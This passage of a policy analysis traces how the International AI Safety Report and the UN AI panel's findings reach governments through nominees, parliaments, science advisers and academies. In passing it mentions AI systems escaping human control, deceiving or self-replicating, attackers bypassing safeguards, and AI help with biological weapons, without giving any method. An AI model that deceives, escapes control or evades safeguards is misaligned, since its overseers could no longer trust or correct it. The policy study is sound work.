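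Each line of the summary is accurate, but it gives only the mild examples. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under malfunctions and biological weapons under malicious use, and the summary mentions neither. It also says that uncertainty about AI progress "highlights a further need" for developers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management. That advice is reasonable, but it comes from the ministry, and the same page correctly says that the Report makes no recommendations.

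In China, state media seem to have spread the Report further than any official publication did. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the need for international coordination as the Report's central theme. It gives China's share of notable AI models in 2024 (24.2%) and has a separate section on how the Report "highlighted" China's own AI safety framework. The coverage is selective, but it also quotes the warning that nobody can recall open-weight models, which is awkward for a country whose companies lead in releasing them.

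In Canada, Japan and Kenya, the nominee's position does not predict whether a report leaves a public trace. Nemer is Canada's chief science adviser and Kerema works in the Kenyan ministry responsible for AI, so both had a shorter path to a minister than Japan's Kitano, who works at a company. The three countries' rows in the table are otherwise the same. Nemer and Kerema may well have briefed ministers privately. For Kenya, which has no testing institute, the harder problem probably comes after the report arrives, because few officials there have the job of working out what a test result means for the country.

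### How the UN report arrives

No one is assigned to take the UN Scientific Panel's report to national governments. The panel's members do not represent their governments, so the report reaches each country through whoever that country sends to the Global Dialogue.

The government representatives at Geneva in July 2026 were mostly diplomats and technology officials. Two ambassadors to the UN chaired the session, and the European Commission's head of digital policy spoke for the EU. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU based its statement on the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. It also describes the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety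 first. A delegate sent to pursue capacity building will probably take home the findings about computing power and neglected languages, and not those about AI agents.

Commentary in China followed a pattern similar to Xu's. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) gives a fairly full account of the evidence, including the dangers of autonomous agents and the shortcomings of a report written in a few months. It begins with the panel's two Chinese members and mentions twice that Chinese open models contributed to the global supply. It ends by describing the report's core message as a balance, in which governments neither wait for problems to be fully exposed nor act hastily, though the panel had put more weight on the danger of acting too late.

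### The American refusal

Bengio has said that the United States gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the final one. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described a panel with members from 30 countries. The February edition names 29, so the refusal seems to have come late, after most of the drafting.

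The Commerce Department, which had held the American seat, has not explained why the United States left its name off the report. Officials may have disliked something in the text, or the administration may no longer have wanted its name on documents of this kind, whatever they contained. The second explanation fits more of the evidence. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, a few weeks before the report was published. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) had already traced the administration's distrust of international AI governance. The White House complained in its AI Action Plan that too many such efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations", and some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy.

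The Report should have been one of the easier documents to accept on those grounds. It recommends no regulation, and the 2026 edition had just dropped bias, the subject most likely to offend. A country with most of the leading developers might still object to a finding about how little those developers disclose.

The administration still sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting in July, where the adviser talked about adoption and economic growth. In June the president had signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The administration seems to object more to endorsing an international account of the risks than to hearing about them.

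American officials had seen the drafts, so they lost little information, but they no longer had a person whose job was to promote the findings at home. Two of the writers, Clare and Casper, did some of that work when they presented the Report at a Washington think tank a week after publication, in the seminar that Xu covered.

### People with two roles

A scientist who helps with an international assessment and also sits on a domestic committee can report a finding to the government with its caveats intact. This is probably the most effective route and the hardest to document, because the scientist may pass the finding on without writing it down. Comparing the assessment with domestic documents can still help, but if both describe the same risks, the domestic writers may have learned of them elsewhere.

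Bengio is the best-known case. While chairing the International AI Safety Report, he also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. His group covered technical ways to reduce the most serious risks. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the Report, chaired another of the groups. The code came out in July 2025, six months after the Report's first full edition.

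The code's safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Report covers all of these except radiological and nuclear weapons. But the list did not have to come from the Report, because the preamble to the AI Act, which became law in 2024, already named weapons, cyberattacks, control and disinformation. The preamble referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley in 2023. The Bletchley summit also commissioned the Report, so the code and the Report would probably have similar lists even if nobody had worked on both. If Bengio did carry something from the Report into the code, it is more likely to be in the detailed safety measures than in the choice of risks.

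India's AI governance guidelines match the Report's wording more closely. Ravindran, who had been India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel since early 2024, chaired the committee behind the guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025. They list malicious uses, bias, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Three of these terms also appear in the Report.

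The guidelines, however, use "systemic risks" to mean disruptions to the AI supply chain, caused for example by market concentration or geopolitical instability, while the Report uses the term for effects on society such as job losses. Loss of control was also in the Bletchley declaration, which India signed, and bias and transparency had been standard topics in AI policy for years. Ravindran's double role still makes it plausible that the Report had some influence on the guidelines' vocabulary. The guidelines' main policy conclusion, that India does not need a separate AI law for now, could not have come from the Report, which takes no position on legislation. Ravindran has since joined the UN Scientific Panel, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and now links India to both assessments.

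Australia's experience suggests that a well-placed person is not enough to see a policy through. Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist and the country's first nominee, also belonged to the 12-member expert group that advised the government on guardrails for high-risk AI, according to the Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group*. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists that group among the Report's Australian contributors. Fox's two roles may have helped bring about the 2024 guardrails proposal, but the government still dropped it.

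In China the overlap is larger, and the document is more recent. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. Zeng, China's nominee, who is now listed at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, an informal reviewer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The contributors included Malcolm Murray, who led one of that Report's chapters, and Ya-Qin Zhang, one of its senior advisers.

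The World Internet Conference sorts risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It names the first three as the most pressing. Most of the content matches that of Bengio and colleagues, but the risks are grouped differently, which matters to officials. The World Internet Conference puts loss of control with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as a malfunction, next to ordinary reliability problems. The World Internet Conference also says that the conditions that could trigger such risks are poorly understood.

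It also recommends measures including testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down. An assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference attributes its risk analysis to safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments, so its writers had other sources. The views are those of the writing group and do not represent any country, but a Chinese official could use the document much as a British official might use advice from a national academy.

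*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the one clear case of a document that draws on the International AI Safety Report. It describes itself as a synthesis of research proposals from the Report and other recent frameworks. Its steering committee included Bengio and three of the Report's senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. But the Consensus sets priorities for researchers, and a government can welcome it without changing any policy.

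These overlaps affect how much weight a minister should give to agreement between documents. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw views on AI risk converging across international forums, partly because of the two assessments. Some of that convergence is real scientific agreement, but some of it arises because the same few dozen people take part in several forums. An adviser who presents the EU code, the Singapore document and the International AI Safety Report as three separate confirmations of a risk overstates the evidence.

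Newer appointees may carry findings into government more directly. Maksym Andriushchenko, another chapter lead on the 2026 Report, joined the EU's panel of independent experts on the AI Act in June, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). That panel can formally alert authorities to serious risks. In Japan, Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy and sits on the UN Scientific Panel. This gives the UN panel's findings a more direct route to the cabinet than those of the International AI Safety Report, whose Japanese nominee is at Sony. Of the two, however, only the Sony nominee has the job of promoting findings.

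### Parliamentary researchers

Legislators need another route, because ministries work for ministers, and opposition members cannot ask them for advice. Many parliaments therefore employ researchers who write impartial briefings for members of all parties. In Britain, Rough wrote one of these briefings, *AI safety* (2026), for the House of Commons Library in October.

The briefing's published summary covers much of the same ground as the International AI Safety Report, including AI-assisted cybercrime, biological weapons and systems that might escape human control. It starts with biased training data, which the 2026 edition of the Report leaves out. The summary does not mention the Report, although the British government helps to produce it. It links to a charity's paper on AI safety, academic articles, newspaper coverage, parliamentary debates and companies' own statements.

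Members lost some precision as a result. Rough's summary says the safety filters on commercial systems "are not infallible". In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues had reported that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The second statement would be much more useful to a member deciding whether filters are an adequate defence.

The Library had good reasons to use other sources. By October the Report's evidence was almost a year old, and members wanted to know about the summer's incidents with AI agents. They also needed details of British law that an international assessment would not include. Rough could tell them that the government had taken new powers to regulate AI-generated illegal content but had not yet used them.

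Select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise each department, can call scientists to give evidence without waiting for a report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Three closely match findings in the International AI Safety Report: outsiders cannot verify safety claims, incident reporting is not mandatory, and nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. The opening chapter of *Guardrails for growth* supports its account of the dangers mainly with the committee's own witnesses and the head of MI5.

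The committee's proposals include legal powers to examine models and halt their deployment, which Bengio and colleagues neither recommend nor oppose. Its members could have arrived at these proposals without reading the Report. In January 2025, Kyle sent a copy to the chair of a different parliamentary committee.

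## Chief science advisers and science councils

Many heads of government have a chief science adviser who can, in principle, take a finding from the International AI Safety Report straight to the decision-maker. Britain has had such an adviser since 1964, and Canada, Australia, India and New Zealand created similar posts later. But chief advisers and their councils have published little about frontier AI risk since 2023. Most of their published advice on AI is about growth, research or dependence on foreign suppliers.

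### How the model works

A chief adviser usually runs a small office that does no research of its own. A minister asks a question, or the adviser persuades a minister to ask it. The office works out which parts science can answer, consults specialists and the scientists in other ministries, and summarizes their answers in a few pages. The adviser signs the summary, which is often a letter, and can explain it in person. The government may publish it within days, after months or not at all.

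Australia followed these steps for generative AI. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, science minister Ed Husic asked the National Science and Technology Council about the technology's opportunities and risks over the next two, five and ten years. Researchers from the national academies' networks wrote the response, which the government received by late March. In June ministers published it with a consultation paper on AI rules, and the consultation led to the 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails. The government later dropped the proposal, but few pieces of AI advice in any country can be traced so clearly from request to policy.

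The speed is valuable for a subject like AI. At METR's latest doubling time, a capability grows by only about a third in seven weeks. A chief adviser who asked a few specialists to update an ageing finding from the Report could give a minister a much more current version.

Access to decision-makers matters as much as speed. Britain's Council for Science and Technology, a group of academics, engineers and business people, advises the prime minister and cabinet. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it jointly with John Browne, a former head of BP. Before the council sent a letter asking the government to support photonics, the technology of generating and detecting light, its members met the prime minister's special advisers, so some of the people around the prime minister already knew the argument when the letter arrived. The council emailed the letter on 19 February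 2026 and the government published it on 9 March, according to the council's *CST advice on growth and global leadership in photonics* (2026).

The chief science adviser model depends heavily on one person holding the post. New Zealand's prime minister had a chief science adviser, Juliet Gerrard, whose office published a report on AI in healthcare in 2023. Her term ended in mid-2024 and the government left the post empty into 2025. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out while it was vacant. New Zealand's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel went to a ministry's science adviser, who had no comparable access to the prime minister.

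Advisers also depend on ministers to ask for their advice. A minister who expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to ask, and an adviser who keeps raising the subject risks losing the minister's attention. Councils are less exposed to this problem because they can propose their own subjects, though they may not choose frontier AI risk. In December 2025, members of Britain's council considered project proposals for the coming year, according to its minutes (Council for Science and Technology, 2026).

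### Britain after Bletchley

Britain's Government Office for Science, which McLean heads, did work on frontier risk at the start. Its paper "Future Risks of Frontier AI" was one of several the government published in October 2023 to prepare for the Bletchley summit. The paper described five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and others in which very capable systems are hard to control. It concluded that the evidence could not rule out a threat to humanity's existence from such systems, though many experts thought this very unlikely.

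Before any international assessment existed, the British chief adviser's office described a frightening possibility, stated how weak the evidence was and gave ministers a range of futures to plan for. The Bletchley summit then commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain set up the testing institute that became the AI Security Institute. The report and the institute took over surveying the risks, so the chief adviser's office had less reason to continue.

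In March 2024, members of the Council for Science and Technology met their American counterparts and discussed the outcomes of the Bletchley summit, among other AI topics. The two groups sent Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden a joint statement on their shared priorities for science and technology, according to the council's record of the meeting.

After that, the Council for Science and Technology mostly treated AI as an industry. According to its minutes, the agenda for the first meeting of its new members in 2025 included a National Data Library and the government's plans for data. *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), the council's next advice on AI, made six recommendations about skills, finance and infrastructure. In December 2025 the members discussed AI as one of several "niches" in which Britain might gain an advantage, alongside photonics and advanced materials.

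### The sovereignty letter

In July 2026 the council wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and the letter became public on 19 October. It warned that Britain "risks becoming a high-value AI customer" with little say in how the technology develops, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. The council wanted a national plan for AI sovereignty, by which it meant having enough influence over AI to pursue Britain's own goals, gain economic and public value from it and cope under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026).

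The council recommended that ministers map the country's AI infrastructure, appoint one official to coordinate investment, strengthen skills, research and access to data, and try out British models in national security and in public services such as healthcare. It advised Britain to keep access to the leading foreign systems rather than cut itself off.

The risks in the letter are therefore economic and strategic: losing influence, losing value to foreign firms and being vulnerable if a supplier withdraws. Neither Koopman nor EconoTimes mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or either international assessment. News stories often leave out references, so the letter may still cite one of the assessments. But none of the reported recommendations depends on the International AI Safety Report's findings. The UN Scientific Panel's findings about who owns the world's computing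 power would have been more useful to the council.

One recommendation is relevant to the Report's findings about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The council suggested that ministers consider the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for an open-source British model. Such a model would probably be well behind the frontier and so less dangerous. Ministers would need an adviser to tell them this, but there is no indication in the published accounts that the council discussed it.

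The government's top science council was already treating AI as a matter of national advantage in 2025, and nobody seems to have asked it about frontier risk. The evidence therefore suggests that the shift from risk to foreign suppliers took place in the wider advice system, not within the council. In 2023 the government asked its chief adviser's office what might go wrong with AI, and by 2026 the council was advising on what Britain should own.

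Concern about dependence also dates back to at least 2023. Soon after the government created its science department that year, a separate advisory body, the AI Council, recommended guaranteed access to the most advanced AI for national security. It listed this alongside understanding what models can and cannot do before anyone deploys them. By 2026 different organisations were handling these two concerns.

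Events also pushed the council to focus on Britain's dependence on other countries. The House of Commons science committee cited US restrictions on access to Anthropic's latest models to argue that Britain cannot rely on its allies, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that the committee called for an "over-arching plan" for technology sovereignty in the same month as the council's letter.

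Dependence on foreign models is also a safety problem, because the AI Security Institute can only test models it can access. If Washington can restrict a model, it may also be able to delay the evidence a British minister relies on. An adviser could have used this to connect the sovereignty question to the Report's finding that developers hold much of the evidence. In the accounts of the letter, access to foreign models matters because British users need them.

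It is hard to tell whether ministers used the advice. On 24 October, five days after the letter was published, the Treasury announced a package to scale up British AI firms and protect the country from threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Ministers had received the letter about three months earlier, so it could have influenced the package. But the Commons committee and British technology companies had been asking for similar things, so the similarity is weak evidence of who persuaded the Treasury.

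### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

The letter arrived during a reorganisation of government. On 21 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, abolished the science department and divided its work among three other departments, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026). Three days later the government announced an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and until recently a science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham.

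The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce as a model. In 2020 the taskforce ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and it helped companies make them. The Cabinet Office credits Vallance with leading it, though the venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired it for most of that year. The Cabinet Office concludes from this example that a unit with real powers and clear accountability to the prime minister gets results.

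A vaccine unit has a clear goal, and scientists can run trials to test whether its product is safe. The AI Taskforce has broader aims: growth, better public services and the use of AI across government. People often disagree about whether a particular use of frontier AI is safe enough. During the pandemic, a separate advisory group, SAGE, weighed the scientific evidence for ministers. The government has modelled the AI Taskforce on the vaccine unit, but its announcement describes no equivalent of SAGE.

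Ministers had already used the Vaccines Taskforce as a model in 2023, when they set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. That group worked on safety and grew into the AI Security Institute. Responsibility for the institute has now moved into the same central office as the new Taskforce, so one office oversees both the officials who test frontier models and those who promote AI in public services. This should make it easier for test results to reach the prime minister, but it may also make it easier for the promoters' enthusiasm to affect how the testers present those results.

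The Cabinet Office's announcement gives the serving chief scientific adviser no role and mentions the post only as Vallance's former job. According to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), the Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to Narayan, and Ollie Ilott became its director general in August. The chief adviser can still write to Burnham about AI, but Vallance now chairs the unit that runs AI strategy and has the same access to Burnham.

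Vallance knows how to explain uncertain science to a prime minister, and few people in government could read the International AI Safety Report more expertly. But he has moved from giving independent advice as chief scientific adviser to chairing the Taskforce, which directs and carries out the government's strategy. In that role, he would find it awkward to tell the prime minister that a finding is a reason to slow down.

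Prime ministers have also relied on personal AI advisers from outside the scientific civil service. One of them, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, now works for Anthropic. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described his new job as global lobbying and called his plan to stay on as head of ARIA, a public research funder, a clear conflict of interest. Chief scientific advisers usually come from universities and return to them, which gives some protection against such conflicts.

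### Canada, Australia, India and the United States

Mona Nemer was unusually well placed to carry findings into the Canadian government, as both Chief Science Advisor and a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. Any advice she gave on frontier AI was private or attracted little notice. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 came from Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, and its main themes are public trust and technological sovereignty. It includes over C$2 billion to spread the use of AI and teach people about it, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Solomon wrote that Canadians want AI that is "safe, reliable, and sovereign", so the British council's preoccupation is not confined to Britain.

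Australia's science council has direct access to the prime minister, who chairs it. The Chief Scientist, Tony Haymet, is its executive officer. At its meeting on 5 November 2025, Anthony Albanese spoke about recent talks among Pacific leaders on AI and its effects on work, according to the National Science and Technology Council (2025). A month later the government dropped its guardrails proposal. That decision was closer to the published advice of the Productivity Commission, which works on economics, than to the scientists' 2023 report that had helped to start the process.

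In India the chief adviser had a larger role. Ajay Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, chaired an advisory group on AI governance, and a subcommittee published draft guidelines for comment in January 2025. Ravindran's committee then wrote the final version. Sood could bring several ministries together, which matters for risks that no single ministry is responsible for, but the IT ministry issued the final guidelines rather than his office.

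Under Biden, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) studied AI mainly as a research tool. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao described at its April 2024 meeting how AI had predicted millions of stable new materials, which could save laboratories the cost of making and testing poor candidates. Biden's administration handled the dangers of AI mostly through an executive order and a testing institute in the Commerce Department.

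Donald Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in January 2025 but named its first 13 members only on 25 March 2026 (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026). The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out seven weeks earlier, when the council had no appointed members. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes the new membership in its title. Chip makers know a great deal about AI, but they also profit when companies build more of it.

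Others in Washington deal with frontier AI. The White House has set up a task force to carry out an accord with six developers, and under the plan the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre have informally begun reporting to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). Trump took on a new AI adviser in September, but Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw little reason to expect a change on safety.

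The table lists the main published work on AI from each adviser or council.

| | Adviser or council | Work on AI | Written for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government Office for Science | Scenarios for frontier AI in 2030 (2023) | Bletchley summit | Other bodies took over the risk work |
| United Kingdom | Council for Science and Technology | Sovereignty letter (2026) | AI minister | Support for British AI firms; link unclear |
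| Australia | National Science and Technology Council | Report on generative AI (2023) | Science minister | Consultation, then a guardrails proposal, later dropped |
| India | Principal Scientific Adviser's advisory group | Draft governance guidelines (2025) | Government and public comment | Final guidelines from the IT ministry |
| Canada | Chief Science Advisor | None known on frontier risk | | AI minister led the national strategy |
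| New Zealand | Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor | Report on AI in healthcare (2023) | Prime minister | Post empty from mid-2024 into 2025 |
| United States | PCAST | AI as a research tool (2024) | President | New council without members until March 2026 |

### Why other bodies took over

Only the 2023 British paper concentrated on frontier risk, and it predates the International AI Safety Report. None of the later work in the table clearly turns a finding from the Report into advice. At least in public, advice on frontier AI risk has therefore come more from testing institutes, ministries and the offices around heads of government than from chief advisers.

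Chief science advisers may have had a larger role than public documents show, because they do much of their work in conversation. McLean or Nemer may have explained the Report to a prime minister several times without leaving a document. The available evidence still suggests a limited role. Government announcements of large AI decisions, such as Australia's plan, Canada's strategy and the British reorganisation, credited ministers, economists and special units.

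It makes sense for a minister to consult a testing institute before a chief science adviser. An adviser with a small office can summarise what others have found about a model but cannot test it, and in frontier AI the important evidence is often a test result from the past month. A testing institute has the staff, and sometimes the access, to produce that evidence.

Chief advisers have one advantage over an institute. Britain's chief scientific adviser works across government and has counterparts in individual ministries, including health and defence. The adviser could take findings about biological weapons to the officials who plan for outbreaks without testing any models. Scotland's chief scientific adviser, Calum Semple, was working on a related problem in March 2026. A new board was discussing how to improve scientific input into government strategies, and Semple called these links the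 greatest concern, according to the minutes of Scotland's science advisory council, SSAC (2026). Scotland was due to launch its AI strategy three days later.

Britain's most prominent scientific advice on AI in late 2026 also came from a testing body. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, Burnham's letter to the committee of MPs who chair the select committees, came out a few hours later. The Council for Science and Technology's letter had taken about three months to be published.

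## National academies and the independence of their advice

National academies choose their own members, so they depend less on a minister's goodwill than chief science advisers do. But governments still pay for much of the academies' work and choose many of the questions they answer. Both can limit what an academy tells the government, even if nobody interferes with its conclusions.

### How an academy study works

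The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the government under a charter from Congress. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from them. The result was *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

Before a study starts, staff and board members negotiate a "statement of task" with the sponsor that sets the questions, cost and duration, according to the National Academy of Engineering. A governing committee must approve the statement, and sometimes changes it or turns the study down. Under their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the National Academies refuse work that has too little evidence behind it or would require value judgements. This protects their credibility, but it could keep them away from some of the hardest questions about frontier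 AI, such as how much a government should spend to prevent a loss of control when experts disagree about whether it is likely.

Sponsors may nominate committee members, but under the procedure the National Academies described in 2016, the president of the National Academy of Sciences had the final say. The National Academies generally try to exclude people with financial conflicts of interest, and since 2017 their reports have disclosed any that remain, according to *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* in The Scientist. These checks can miss ties. POGO (2021), a US watchdog group, found that seven of the 14 members of a committee on alleged overcharging by drug makers had undisclosed ties, in addition to two members with disclosed conflicts.

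The biosecurity committee had 12 members. Heidi Howard led Google DeepMind's evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from language models, and Ethan Jackson worked at Microsoft, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*. Because the study excluded general chatbots, these ties probably mattered less than ties to biotechnology. Patrick Boyle was chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells biological engineering services, and co-chair Lynda Stuart ran the Institute for Protein Design, a centre for the kind of tool the study examined. Most people who understand these tools work with them, so a committee without such ties would probably have known less about them.

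The committee reviewed the literature and held three public meetings between August and October 2024, but deliberated in private. Nine outside experts then commented on the draft. Committees must answer every comment but need not agree with it, and outside arbiters decide whether the answers are adequate. The sponsor does not see the draft and cannot suggest changes. These rules are stricter than those for the International AI Safety Report, in which government nominees and AI companies comment on drafts. But the comments stay confidential, so readers cannot learn what the reviewers objected to.

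The Academies released the study in March 2025, more than 16 months after Biden's order. The sponsors briefed the committee in June 2024, nearly eight months after the order. This timeline was not unusually slow, since another Academies study, for the US drug regulator, had a 16-month contract, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA quietly kicks off process*. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow about twentyfold in 16 months.

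The sponsor's priorities can also change during a study. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office, according to Reuters' *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*, so the study went to an administration that had not asked for it.

The National Academies do not revise past reports, although they may study a topic again. For urgent questions they offer "rapid expert consultations", which they describe as timely answers to narrow questions, without consensus findings or recommendations. A government could use one to update an older finding from the International AI Safety Report. The Academies can also pay for a study themselves, as they did in 2025 during the American dispute over climate rules.

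### Two reports on AI and biological weapons

The Academies' report and the International AI Safety Report both examined whether AI makes biological attacks easier. They came out eleven months apart, and a minister who read only their main conclusions might think they conflict.

| | National Academies, March 2025 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can AI tools help design a disease agent that could cause an epidemic, and can they help defend against one? | Does general-purpose AI help people develop biological or chemical weapons? |
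| Systems | Tools trained on biological data; general chatbots excluded | Chatbots and AI agents, plus biological tools that are broad in scope or that agents can operate |
| Evidence | Published research and expert testimony; nothing classified | Published research, including developers' own tests |
| Newest evidence | About the end of 2024 | November 2025 |
| Main conclusion | Tools can design toxins but not a new virus | AI provides relevant help, but its effect on the actual risk is very uncertain |
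| Recommendations | Yes, to named agencies | None |

The National Academies committee concluded that available biological tools could design toxins, but that the harm would probably be local. The tools might also predict a few features that make an existing pathogen more harmful, though data were scarce. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

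Bengio and colleagues reported that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several studies have compared people with AI help to people with only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and quickly went out of date. A newer one found that models without safeguards helped substantially on harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps towards a weapon.

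Most of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in scope. The Academies' committee mainly studied whether AI can design something dangerous, while Bengio and colleagues also studied whether it can help more people make something dangerous that already exists. Someone who wants to release a known pathogen needs laboratory skill rather than a new design, and a chatbot may provide some of that skill. The committee's finding about viruses therefore does not rule out a risk from chatbots.

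Advisers can no longer repeat the committee's statement that no tool can design a virus. Bengio and colleagues later reported that a model trained on biological data had generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first AI design of an entire genome. That virus infects bacteria, and the result does not show that a tool could design one that infects people.

The committee's main recommendation has held up better. It proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for particular datasets and abilities and respond when they appeared. For example, it said that if a model could "predictably" generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of weapons. The bacterial virus arguably met that condition within a year, depending on how one reads "predictably".

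One real disagreement remains, over physical obstacles. The committee stressed that a design is harmless until somebody produces it and that biological tools do not necessarily make production easier. Bengio and colleagues describe experts as divided. Some think AI help makes weapons somewhat easier to develop, while others think novices still face serious barriers in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. The committee did not have to settle this question for chatbots because it had excluded them.

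The reports also differ on data. The committee wanted public funding for biological datasets that anyone could use to train AI, although it regarded new data as the best early sign of a new danger. Bengio and colleagues list removing pathogen data from training among the possible safeguards. A government could do both by publishing most data and withholding the rest, but its advisers would have to decide which data are too dangerous to publish.

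Since 2024, general-purpose AI agents have become able to operate specialised biological tools for people who lack the training to use them. In its spring 2026 progress review, NTI, a US group that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that AI coding agents had lowered the barriers to computational biology. A new study that left out chatbots would miss much of the problem. The Academies could not easily have widened the earlier study once it had begun, because sponsors must agree to any substantial change.

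In this study, an academy did the same job as an international assessment rather than translating the findings of one. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report had appeared only two months earlier. It is hard to tell whether officials used the study. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, but a shared subject is weak evidence that the study influenced the policy.

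### Academies as reviewers, and the European system

Two national academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, reviewed the draft of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which lists them under civil society, alongside think tanks and campaign groups. Reviewing gave them an early look at the findings but did not oblige them to explain those findings to their governments. The Royal Society's large study of AI, *Science in the Age of AI*, examined how AI is changing research and came out in May 2024, before either full edition of the safety report. It is unclear whether either academy has since used what it learned from the review to advise ministers.

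The European Union gives academies a more formal role. Under the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which the European Commission set up in 2015, the Commission poses a question and SAPEA, a consortium of networks representing more than a hundred academies, reviews the evidence. Seven chief scientific advisers appointed by the Commission then publish a short opinion with recommendations. Defenders can point out that anyone can check the recommendations against a review the advisers did not write. The Commission does not control either text, but it chooses the questions and pays for the work.

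In July 2023 the European Commission asked how to speed up the responsible use of AI in science. Its scientific advisers and SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, both reported in April 2024, and the advisers recommended a European institute to give researchers computing power, data and expertise. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. RAISE matches the recommendation fairly closely, though others had also asked for such an institute.

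However, the advisers had answered a question about adopting AI, not about its dangers. For frontier risk, the Commission relies mainly on its AI Office and the scientific panel created by the AI Act. The mechanism would still work well with the International AI Safety Report. The Report already reviews the evidence, so the advisers could start from it and write only the recommendations.

### The Science Council of Japan

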